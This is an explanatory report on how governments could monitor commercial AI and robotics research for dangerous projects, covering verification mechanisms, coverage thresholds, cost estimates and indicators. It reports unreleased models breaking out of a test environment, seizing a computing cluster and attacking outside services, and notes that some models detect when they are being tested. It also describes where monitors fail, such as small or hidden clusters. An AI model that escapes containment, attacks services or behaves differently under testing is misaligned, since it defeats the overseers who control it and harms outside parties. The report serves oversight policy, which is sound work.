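# Monitoring commercial AI and robotics research for dangerous projects

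## What counts as a dangerous project, and why outsiders see little of it

Companies do most of the world's work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and much of its work on robots. Governments and the public usually find out what a company has built when the product ships or when something goes wrong. Since at least 2009, researchers have discussed whether a government or a non-governmental body could detect dangerous projects earlier by monitoring the research itself. Here, a dangerous project is research or development that could cause mass harm through misuse, loss of human control over an AI system, or diversion to weapons, even if nobody working on it intends harm.

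Monitoring means gathering the same kinds of information about research repeatedly, so that somebody can notice a change and act on it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) describes measurement as any gathering of information that reduces uncertainty, and treats monitoring as measurement over time. Suppose a government tracks new uses of AI in computer security and finds that tools for attack are multiplying much faster than tools for defence. A single count would not have shown this trend, which gives the government a reason to support defence. An indicator is an observable fact that makes it more or less likely that a project is dangerous, and most of the skill in monitoring lies in choosing and interpreting indicators.

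Two related activities are often also called monitoring. One is evaluation, which tests an individual system. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems with the same tests and found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people. Whittlestone and Clark suggested repeating such tests continuously, which would turn them into monitoring.

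Verification checks whether somebody is keeping to an agreed rule. Uppsala University (2026) describes a pure case from the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. People monitoring AI research mostly lack such a clear target, because in most places no rule yet defines what is forbidden.

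### Three kinds of target

A declared project is one the monitoring body knows about, and a hidden project is one whose existence somebody conceals from it. The difference matters because the monitoring body can request records only from companies and laboratories it knows about.

The most obvious target is a known company whose internal work becomes hazardous. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, counts OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations because of their expertise and resources. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Scher also notes that such companies are trying to automate the labour of their own engineers and researchers. If one of them succeeded, AI systems might do most of its research while its offices and product list looked the same as before. (The AI incidents of 2026, a matter for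 the section on company reports, also involved known companies.)

Civilian research that somebody turns to weapons is harder to anticipate. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) recount how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many others that the software predicted would be far more toxic than VX. This was a demonstration, not an attempt to make weapons, and a predicted toxin is still a long way from a weapon. But the work was dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and harmful purposes, and a small drug company would be unlikely to appear on any list of leading AI developers.

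Scher's example of a hidden project is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), run by a state with tight security and data centres that nobody outside has located. The original Manhattan Project was kept secret from the public, but Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that extensive espionage inside it helped the Soviet Union towards its 1949 bomb test. Scher also considers small hidden projects run by rogue academics or poorly funded groups, perhaps with ideological motives, and expects them to advance slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach. Even a state's secret programme may deal with the commercial world when it rents chips or hires staff, and Scher suggests that financial intelligence could detect both.

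### What AI research needs, and what shows from outside

Progress in AI depends on compute, data and algorithms, and on skilled people to combine them. Compute is either the computing work that trains and runs AI systems or the hardware that does it. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. Data is what a model learns from, and algorithms are the methods used to train and run it.

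Scher judges that, of these, only data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that this footprint is fairly easy to track at present because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the existing stock, weighted by performance, sits in relatively few large data centres. Algorithms are harder to track, since a valuable trade secret may be an idea that an employee can memorise and take elsewhere. Data is bulkier, but Scher expects improvements in it to be difficult to detect. A finished model is also hard to spot because, according to Barnett, even the largest openly available ones take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

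Researchers also leave traces when they take jobs, publish papers and move between countries. Few people can advance the frontier (the next section gives estimates), so Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

Neither trace is permanent, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that needs 27,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in three years, other things being equal. The high end shouldn't be extrapolated over three years, since it would imply a run needing less than one chip. Many research ideas can already be tested on a handful of chips, as the section on indicators explains.

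Dangerous projects may also become harder to detect through the people working on them. Scher writes that most AI research today needs both experts and compute, but that it will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at the work. The term for this is AI R&D automation, meaning the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. But Scher also writes that intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive surveillance of people.

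Outsiders can observe some of a robot's physical features, such as its size, weight and payload. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* lists rules about such features among the possible methods of verification. When the dangerous part is the software, the paper's remaining methods are intrusive inspections and restrictions on computing infrastructure.

### Why public release is too late

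Frontier developers often use their models in their own work before releasing them to the public, and some models are never released. During this internal deployment, a model may already be writing code, running experiments or helping to design its successor, while customers, journalists and independent testers cannot examine it.

Barnett argues for looking earlier because the hardware that a monitor has to find shrinks by a factor of thousands once training ends. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few. Deletion is also hard to verify, because weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are easy to copy and the owner may have no way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore considers developing a catastrophically dangerous model, and not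 only releasing it, almost impossible to reverse. He is most concerned about models that can automate AI research, since they could speed up progress merely by running, and their danger may be less apparent than that of a model with an obvious destructive skill.

His category is very wide and includes models that somebody could modify to help develop a harmful one. A reader who finds that too broad will apply the argument to fewer systems. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and write with a possible international halt to AI development in mind, so they ask for more certainty than a government with milder aims would need, as Barnett concedes. But the gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to use it does not depend on any of this, and that gap alone makes a model's release a poor time to first inspect it.

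Outsiders may also discover a dangerous project too late to do anything about it. Shulman and Armstrong observed that states can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement after the fact. They feared that this would fail for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid sequence in which AI systems design ever better successors, because the violator might emerge strong enough to ignore sanctions. That scenario remains speculative. A more ordinary difficulty is that outside testers cannot evaluate a model without access to it. Scher accepts that testing is useless against an entirely secret project, but it can work if a company gives the authorities access before deployment. Even then, the results can only prompt further investigation, partly because some models can now detect when they are being tested.

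### From arms control to public measurement

The proposal to monitor AI research began as a question about arms control. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed a dispute between writers who wanted regulation to slow AI research and others who replied that competition between countries would defeat it, as they believed it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. He also suggested that early AI systems might search data from mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs that anyone was building something more advanced.

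Two years later Shulman and Armstrong argued that a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. They concluded that verifying an agreement would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both throughout every participating country. They wrote before leading models were normally trained in large data centres. Barnett's account of concentrated hardware has weakened their claim a good deal for big training runs, but the claim still describes the problem of small experiments quite well.

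Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed these ideas in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, under the heading "International mass surveillance". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks.) They judged large-scale surveillance ethically problematic, thought politicians were unlikely to accept it for the sake of AGI alone, and doubted that it would always be necessary. Others had argued that a team could build AGI in secret much more easily than a bomb, but they replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investment, which methods short of mass surveillance might detect. Two other obstacles they raised remain. Nobody had found a clear line between AGI and narrower AI, so a monitor would have trouble specifying what to look for, and developers who considered the rules a nuisance might follow only the letter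 of them.

Other critics object to the premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has called for global surveillance of AI and robotics research. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI*, a draft book chapter, replies that precautionary restraints are easiest to justify when harm is highly probable, tangible and immediate, and that technology forecasts seldom support that much confidence. This objection applies more strongly to restricting research than to monitoring it, but surveillance on Bostrom's scale has drawbacks even if it never leads to a ban.

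Whittlestone and Clark, of the University of Cambridge and Anthropic, proposed a monitoring plan that did not include surveillance. They argued that governments lacked the information to deal even with the AI already on sale, and that much of what they needed was public. Officials could count research papers by topic and country, follow scores on standard tests, examine commercial systems for harmful flaws and track who controlled the talent, data and computing resources. The technologies worrying policymakers at the time, such as convincing fake video, had been in research for more than a decade, so someone following that research could have seen them coming. The plan was cheap and raised few civil liberties concerns.

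A footnote also limits the programme, saying that governments would not seek more information about a company's products than an ordinary customer could get, or claim privileged access to its intellectual property. This protects trade secrets but leaves governments with almost no view of internal deployment. Such a programme could warn of a general trend in AI, but it would have little chance of warning about a particular model that a company had not released.

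### Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 paper also deals with arms control, but lists far more tools. It assumes a treaty like the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, under which states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and ban research likely to advance frontier AI. The treaty would restrict research because a limit on compute alone would let progress continue through better data and algorithms. Companies could still sell their existing models. Scher leaves open exactly which research the treaty would forbid and asks how governments could check that nobody was doing it. Scher uses "verification" broadly, to include some measures that only prevent or discourage violations.

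| Group | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little else to find |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, software on work devices, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must make sure that the checks cover all the work |
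| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, automated screening of what models write, lists of approved models | The checks reach only chips that inspectors have located |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of models able to do AI research, securing algorithms and data | Secrecy may delay a hidden project without revealing whether it has advanced |

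Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for hidden projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated methods, mainly AI review of code and screening of what models are doing, with a human inspector who steps in only when the software flags something. The reviewing system might report only that a piece of code breaks the rules. Shulman proposed similar machine inspectors in 2010, which could see a state's secrets but would report only treaty violations.

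Scher also values checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods, because this could expose research done in secret. A secret team might develop a new algorithm on a few chips of its own and then want to use a large, monitored data centre to exploit it. Inspectors who reviewed the code there could find the algorithm even if they had missed the team. They would find nothing if the team also had a large secret data centre, and Scher regards such data centres as the hardest problem.

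Nobody has tried most of the mechanisms in Scher's catalogue on AI research. Scher ranks them by informal judgement and relies on precedents from other fields, some of them weak. For instance, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections, but none ever has. The catalogue also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. Scher also warns that governments could misuse several of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and is uncertain how easy verification would be overall.

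No such treaty exists, so a monitor today must cover a whole industry that is legal and growing, and cannot send police to search a laboratory merely for doing frontier research. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, leaving inspectors with far less activity to sort through. Even without a treaty, a national law or a contract with the company could provide for whistleblower channels, resident auditors, record-keeping and early access to models.

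## Deciding whom to cover, and what wider coverage costs

A monitoring body can't request records until somebody has decided which companies, laboratories or people must supply them, and that decision also determines most of the cost. California is making this decision now as it implements its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a report on how to implement the law, counts the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

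A government could decide whom to cover based on training compute, money, type of activity or individual researcher. It could also cover everyone.

### Where to draw the line

American bills often start from training compute, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. The US Commerce Department used the same figure in a reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) but never brought into force.

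This threshold covers the companies that can afford the largest training runs. When Commerce proposed its rule, it believed the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. A year later, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had crossed 10²⁶ operations.

Commerce also proposed a hardware threshold, which would have applied to companies before they trained anything. It covered any cluster of machines connected by a fast network with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would complete 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. At a third of that speed, which is closer to what engineers achieve in practice, it would need about five weeks.

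People who invent new methods can easily stay below a compute threshold. Scher cites Barnett's investigation of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s (a high-end AI chip) provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is 100,000 times below the usual threshold. Some specialised models are also small. Commerce planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, presumably because a model can be dangerous in biology without being large.

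Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. Even at the low end of Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips, so more routine models cross the threshold. Each year, a fixed threshold therefore misses more dangerous work and catches more harmless work. Commerce intended to update its thresholds, but that helps only if officials revise them about as fast as the technology changes.

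#### Revenue and research spending

An earlier version of California's SB 53 set a revenue threshold of $100 million a year, which an Assembly committee justified as a way to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million. Most of its duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and compute thresholds, and a later Assembly analysis describes a lighter disclosure duty for developers that meet only the compute threshold.

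Revenue is easy to audit, and inflation makes a revenue threshold outdated far more slowly than better algorithms do a compute threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because investors can pay for a very large training run at a company that has sold almost nothing. Carnegie Endowment notes that the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company could pass $500 million in February and not be covered until the following January. Critics quoted in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* worry that companies will stay just under the compute threshold or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold.

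A test based on research spending would close the first gap because it wouldn't depend on what a company earns. But it would probably lead to disputes about accounting. A company may use the same rented chips to train a new model and serve customers on the same day, and a company that wanted to avoid coverage would have an incentive to record the cost as customer service.

#### Type of activity

Another approach is to name the dangerous work and cover whoever does it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends this for AI R&D automation in a 2026 report. IFP wants officials to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. It also describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially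 speed up or automate AI research.

A rule based on activity can cover the small drug company whose software proposed thousands of toxic molecules, while no plausible compute or revenue threshold would. It also exempts a large company that does nothing hazardous. But somebody has to know what a laboratory is doing before they can tell whether the rule applies. In practice the laboratory decides for itself, and a careless one may decide wrongly in good faith.

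Some parts of the list of activities will go out of date faster than others. Designing nerve agents will still be dangerous in twenty years, but a list of hazardous AI research methods covers only those its writers have heard of, so it might miss the most worrying discovery.

Lawmakers who write activity rules must also decide how far along the supply chain the rules apply. CSIS contrasts SB 53, which places duties only on developers, with California's failed Senate Bill 1047, which would also have placed them on computing providers and auditors. Covering computing providers gives the monitoring body a second source of information about a training run, but it also brings in companies that may know very little about what their customers are doing.

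#### Individual researchers

Scher repeats rough estimates, first published with the 2025 draft treaty, of how many people matter to frontier AI. They range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, including all software engineers and everyone employed by AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

The one real advantage of covering individuals rather than employers is that people take their expertise with them when they move. An engineer who leaves a frontier developer to start a secretive company is no longer covered by a rule that applies only to the old employer. But estimates of how many people are relevant differ by a factor of about ten thousand, depending on what "relevant" means. A narrow definition leaves out students, self-taught newcomers and specialists in other fields, some of whom will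 have the next important idea. Covering individuals also means keeping files on named people who have done nothing wrong, a problem discussed in the section on researchers' rights.

This line could also fail within a few years. IFP cites a simple forecasting model from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI systems take over more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. The exact date deserves little weight, but if anything like this happens, a list of human researchers will cover a shrinking part of the work.

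#### Everybody

Covering all AI and robotics research removes the need to choose a threshold and formally exempts nobody, but anyone who wants to hide can avoid monitoring by not registering. The rule also needs a definition of AI research, which again requires deciding whom to cover. A hospital that adjusts a model for reading X-rays is arguably doing AI research, and so is a student training a toy robot. As more programmers build AI into ordinary software, the definition will cover more of them each year without anyone amending it.

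No single test works well for every purpose, so a sensible rule would combine them. It could use compute or hardware to identify most large developers cheaply, an activity test to add small hazardous projects, and revenue to decide how much paperwork each company must do. Using revenue to decide whether a company is covered at all is harder to defend.

### Three schemes of different breadth

Three invented schemes make the choice concrete. No government has proposed them in this form.

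The narrow scheme covers about a dozen frontier developers, close to Commerce's upper figure of 15. IFP names seven leading American AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines. A few foreign developers make up the rest, though a national body could compel only those within its jurisdiction.

The middle scheme covers several hundred organisations with relevant hardware or products, taken here as 400. Besides the frontier developers, it includes operators of large AI data centres, developers of smaller general-purpose models, companies that sell AI tools for biology or chemistry, and makers of autonomous drones and capable robots. The 400 is a guess, and a modest change in the definitions could double or halve it.

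The broad scheme covers all AI and robotics research. The top of Scher's range, taken here as 20 million people, is a rough guide to its size. That figure counts software engineers and chip company staff, but not roboticists as a group.

#### Why a dozen companies may be enough

Supporters of a narrow scheme can argue that if the most capable models come from about a dozen companies, a monitoring body that understands those companies well will see most of the serious hazards that come from scale. Those companies also have the lawyers, security teams and records to answer questions that would overwhelm a startup.

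The idea that needed only eight chips doesn't refute this argument. Scher notes that many methods that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, and that the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. Testing whether an idea works at the frontier will often require a frontier-sized experiment, and many of the people able to run one work at the listed companies.

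Recent trouble has come from the same companies. IFP reports that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the software platform Hugging Face. It adds that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A narrow scheme would at least monitor the right company, provided that it covered internal deployment.

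Monitoring only twelve companies leaves all the others unwatched. Today's twelve may not be the right ones to monitor in three years, and a body that has spent those years getting to know them could be slow to notice another company that should be covered.

#### What a few hundred organisations would add

The middle scheme is for hazards that can arise without a frontier model. A biology model can be dangerous at a thousandth of the usual compute threshold, and an autonomous drone can be dangerous because of its payload, whatever model controls it. Governments already treat some of these hazards as needing their own expertise. For example, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government plans to spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab.

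Data centre operators can also help find other people's projects, since they could notice an unusual customer when a secret team needs to scale up. Monitors could then find a small team that is not on any list.

Covering 400 such organisations would be difficult because they have little in common. An examiner who understands language models may know nothing about toxicology or flight control, so the body would need several kinds of specialist and several kinds of report. Companies at the edge of the scheme would also have reason to complain. A maker of warehouse robots, for example, might spend weeks every year filling in forms that only confirm what officials already knew about its business.

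#### Whether covering everyone would find the small groups

People who favour broad coverage worry that an unknown group could find a much cheaper route to dangerous AI. Every scheme that lists today's important companies would miss it. The finding that half of a sample of innovations needed so little hardware makes this worry more than theoretical.

But broad coverage would mostly miss such a group too. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s small enough to be "effectively undetectable" and knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide. The scheme would therefore collect declarations from millions of people willing to make them, but not from the small secret group that justified it. It could identify honest researchers who have unknowingly come across something hazardous, but officials could get much of that benefit by following published research and giving scientists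 somewhere to ask for advice.

#### The case for no monitoring

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, objects that dangerous general AI has no clear boundary, so any rule would be arbitrary and officials might keep widening it to be safe. This objection is strong against the broad scheme but weaker against the narrow one, because a legislature can identify a dozen companies by their hardware without deciding what general intelligence is.

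The legal scholar John McGinnis would prefer governments to fund safe AI research rather than regulate AI. Funding research does some good even if the danger turns out to be small, and it doesn't drive anyone into hiding. The two approaches also compete for the same small pool of specialists. But officials can't learn what is happening inside a company by giving a grant to a university, and without that information they will have trouble knowing which safety problems to fund. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who surveyed many proposals of both kinds, put regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term.

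A more recent sceptical argument rests on conflicting evidence. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models, while independent measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP concludes that the risks warrant preparation, but only through measures that cost little or bring clear benefits if the danger never arrives. It also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. It recommends voluntary rather than legally required publication by companies for most information about AI capabilities and automated research.

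Voluntary publication has an obvious weakness, because the companies with the most worrying results have the most reason to withhold them. Even so, IFP's tests are a fair standard for any monitoring scheme, and the first thing to test is each scheme's cost.

### What governments spend now

The main American body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to congressional appropriators, compares this with $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) proposes raising CAISI's funding from a base of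 $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027.

Others want CAISI to have much more. IFP has proposed $84 million a year and 184 staff, and calls that a minimum. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested between $50 million and $100 million. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, although he told a House hearing that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrawn it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

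Britain spends more. In its research plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocates the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The Straits Times reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, but doesn't state over how many years. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026.

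Before that increase, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times as large. Transformer also notes that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, which more money alone won't change. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

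In the early 2020s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, the checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. These covered around 1,300 facilities and other locations, at an average of about €115,000 each a year. The cost differs greatly between a research reactor that inspectors rarely visit and a reprocessing plant that they watch constantly.

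### A cost estimate for the three schemes

IFP's proposal comes to about $457,000 per staff member ($84 million divided by 184), including computing and overheads. At that price, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 22 people, fewer than two for each company in the narrow scheme. NIST's request for $28 million would pay for about 61, or five per company, if they did nothing else.

If a body of the size IFP proposes covered only the twelve companies in the narrow scheme, it would have about 15 people for each company, including evaluators, security specialists, lawyers and support staff. If each company had three important sites, such as a main laboratory and two data centres, the body would visit 36 sites.

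The middle scheme keeps those 184 people and adds one person for each of the other 388 organisations, each with one site, for a total of 572 staff and 424 sites. One person per site is generous compared with the IAEA's average spending, but the IAEA has had decades to standardise its work and can leave cameras and seals in place between visits.

The broad scheme adds a yearly declaration from each of 20 million people. If an official spends one hour on each declaration and works 1,600 hours a year, the body needs 12,500 more staff. They would need less equipment than model evaluators, so suppose they cost $200,000 each. Suppose also that the 20 million people work at 100,000 sites and that inspectors visit 1 per cent of those sites each year. If each inspector makes ten visits a year, the body needs another 100 people, each costing as much as a model evaluator.

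Monitoring also costs companies money. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, for paperwork alone. Having outsiders in the building costs much more, because employees must explain systems, prepare access and check what leaves. Suppose that each monitor in the narrow and middle schemes, and each site inspector in the broad one, takes up half the time of an employee who costs $500,000 a year. In the broad scheme, each declaration also takes an hour to write.

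| Yearly figures | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 12 companies | 400 organisations | The same 400, plus 20 million people |
| Sites visited | 36 | 424 | 1,424 |
| State staff | 184 | 572 | About 13,200 |
| Cost to the state | $84 million | $261 million | $2.8 billion |
| Cost to firms and other employers | $47 million | $163 million | $3.2 billion |

Most of the assumptions behind these totals could be wrong by a factor of two. The British figures suggest a higher price for expertise. Dividing £60 million by 100 technical staff gives £600,000 each, although the institute has more than 100 and the money also pays for other things. At that rate, the narrow scheme would cost the state about £110 million. The estimate of the reporting burden may also be too low. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, told Commerce that quarterly reports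 would burden both the companies and the agency reviewing the reports. It asked for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days to answer follow-up questions, instead of the 30 Commerce had proposed.

The broad scheme's cost depends almost entirely on who counts as a researcher. If it covered 50,000 people instead of 20 million, the declarations would need about 31 reviewers and cost the state about $6 million a year. Individual coverage would then be a cheap addition to the middle scheme, but it would be difficult to identify the right 50,000 people without first examining all 20 million.

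Recruitment may constrain even the narrow scheme more than money does. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House hearing that people able to test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to attract them for limited tours of duty. A body that could find suitable people for only 60 of its 184 posts would be a much weaker monitor than one would expect from its budget.

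#### What research itself would lose

The effect on research is harder to put in dollars. In the narrow scheme, each of the 184 monitors would take up half of one employee's time, for a total of 92 person-years annually. Many of those employees would come from safety and security teams, since they can answer the monitors' questions. If the companies don't hire replacements, some of the people who make the models safer will have less time for that work.

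The broad scheme would use 20 million hours, or 12,500 working years, on declarations alone. Most of that time would come from people whose work has no connection with mass harm. A large company can give the task to a compliance department, but in a university group of four, someone has to take time away from experiments to do it. Some small groups would avoid topics that trigger extra questions, and others would move the work abroad, where the monitoring body would see even less of it. The table doesn't include these losses, which grow with the number of small groups covered.

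Delays could burden research more than the hours spent on reporting. Researchers can keep working after filing a yearly declaration, but not while waiting for required approval. Commerce's proposal asked companies to give notice of planned activities up to six months ahead and didn't make them wait for permission. Any of the three schemes would burden research far more if it required approval rather than notice.

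### What bank reports suggest about breadth

American banks already operate under something like a broad scheme. They must report transactions they suspect involve crime to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. The bureau received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. The broad AI scheme would produce more than four times as many declarations.

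In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them. In one year these banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. They employed about 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related work. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of the reports.

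These figures need care because the industry was arguing for lighter rules. The $2.4 billion also paid for other duties, such as checking customers' identities. A bank learns of a follow-up only when an investigator contacts it, but investigators can search the Treasury's database without telling the bank. The share of reports that somebody eventually uses must therefore be higher than 4 per cent, though we can't tell from the survey by how much.

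Even so, the comparison makes an hour per declaration look optimistic. The banks' spending comes to about $3,750 per suspicious activity report. If employers had to investigate before signing each AI declaration, and this took as much work as a bank's report, 20 million declarations would cost $75 billion a year. The true figure would probably be well below that, since most declarations would be routine, but it could easily exceed the $3.2 billion in the table.

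Banks also face penalties for failing to report and very little risk from reporting too much, so they file when in doubt. AI laboratories would do the same under similar rules, and the few alarming reports would be mixed in with many defensive ones. The number of false alarms a monitoring body can handle depends on the base rate, which is discussed in the section on telling a real warning from a false alarm.

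The strongest defence of the bank system is that an investigator who already has a suspect can search years of old reports for accounts and associates that seemed unimportant when the bank filed the reports. A register of AI researchers and projects could help in the same way after an incident, by showing who had worked on a method and where else it might be in use. That is a much stronger reason to keep good records on the organisations a scheme already covers than to collect declarations from 20 million people in the hope of an early warning.

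## Choosing indicators

Once a monitoring body knows whom it covers, it has to decide what to record. A frontier developer generates thousands of numbers about its own work, and most would rise every year as the industry grows, even if nothing dangerous were going on.

A useful indicator should meet five criteria. It tracks danger rather than progress, so a change in it means that harm has become more likely, not just that the company is doing well. It appears early enough for somebody to act. It is hard to falsify, even for a company with good lawyers and a strong motive. It is cheap to collect, and it exposes little private information, such as trade secrets or facts about employees.

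The ratings in this table are informal judgements about whole families of indicators, and a single indicator may do better or worse than its family.

| Family | Tracks danger? | Early? | Hard to falsify? | Cheap? | Private information exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: compute, power, hiring, spending | Weakly | Very | Yes for large totals, no for what they are used for | Yes | Business plans |
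| Research activity: AI R&D automation, experiments run by AI agents | Fairly well | Yes | No, the company keeps the records | Moderately | Methods, staff messages |
| Measured capabilities: cyber, biological, autonomy | Well | After some training, often before release | Partly | No | The model itself |
| Conduct: incidents, missing safeguards, sudden secrecy | Well | Incidents late, the rest earlier | Partly | Yes, until an investigation starts | Security details, names of staff |
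| Intended use or customer | Well for misuse, badly for accidents | Sometimes | No | Moderately | Customer lists |

Inputs become visible first, because a company has to order chips, contract for electricity and hire people months before it can train a large model. Large purchases also leave invoices with suppliers. But an invoice for chips doesn't show whether they will be used to forecast the weather or to train a model that breaks into computers. (The next section covers the physical signs of data centres.)

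Hiring is harder to interpret. A growing research staff used to be a sign of faster progress, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats a shrinking staff as a possible sign that AI systems have taken over the work. It also treats a shift in the research budget from salaries to compute as a possible sign that machines are replacing people.

Research activity shows how a company uses inputs such as chips. An experiment that AI agents run with nobody watching is closer to a loss of control than a large stock of chips is. But proof of such an experiment would have to come from code, internal messages and logs, which the company controls and which also contain its trade secrets and its employees' conversations.

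Some signs of bad conduct are clear evidence of danger but appear only once harm has begun, such as an AI agent attacking an outside service. Inspectors can detect missing safeguards earlier. If a company promised to run a biological test on each new model and then skipped one, an inspector can easily confirm this from a dated record.

Sudden secrecy can be a sign of a dangerous project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him about a possible bomb. AI companies stopped publishing many of their methods years ago for commercial reasons, so a general lack of publications is now a much weaker sign. Monitors can learn more when a company stops reporting a particular figure that it used to publish.

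Intended use can distinguish technically identical projects. A bank might buy software that finds weaknesses in its network so that it can fix them, but a thief could use the same software to break in. However, a dishonest buyer can hide its intentions behind a front company, and a project can cause an accident even if nobody intends harm.

### Estimating training compute

The compute measured against a threshold is the number of chips multiplied by the maximum speed of each, the fraction of that speed the engineers achieve (called utilisation), and the length of the training run in seconds.

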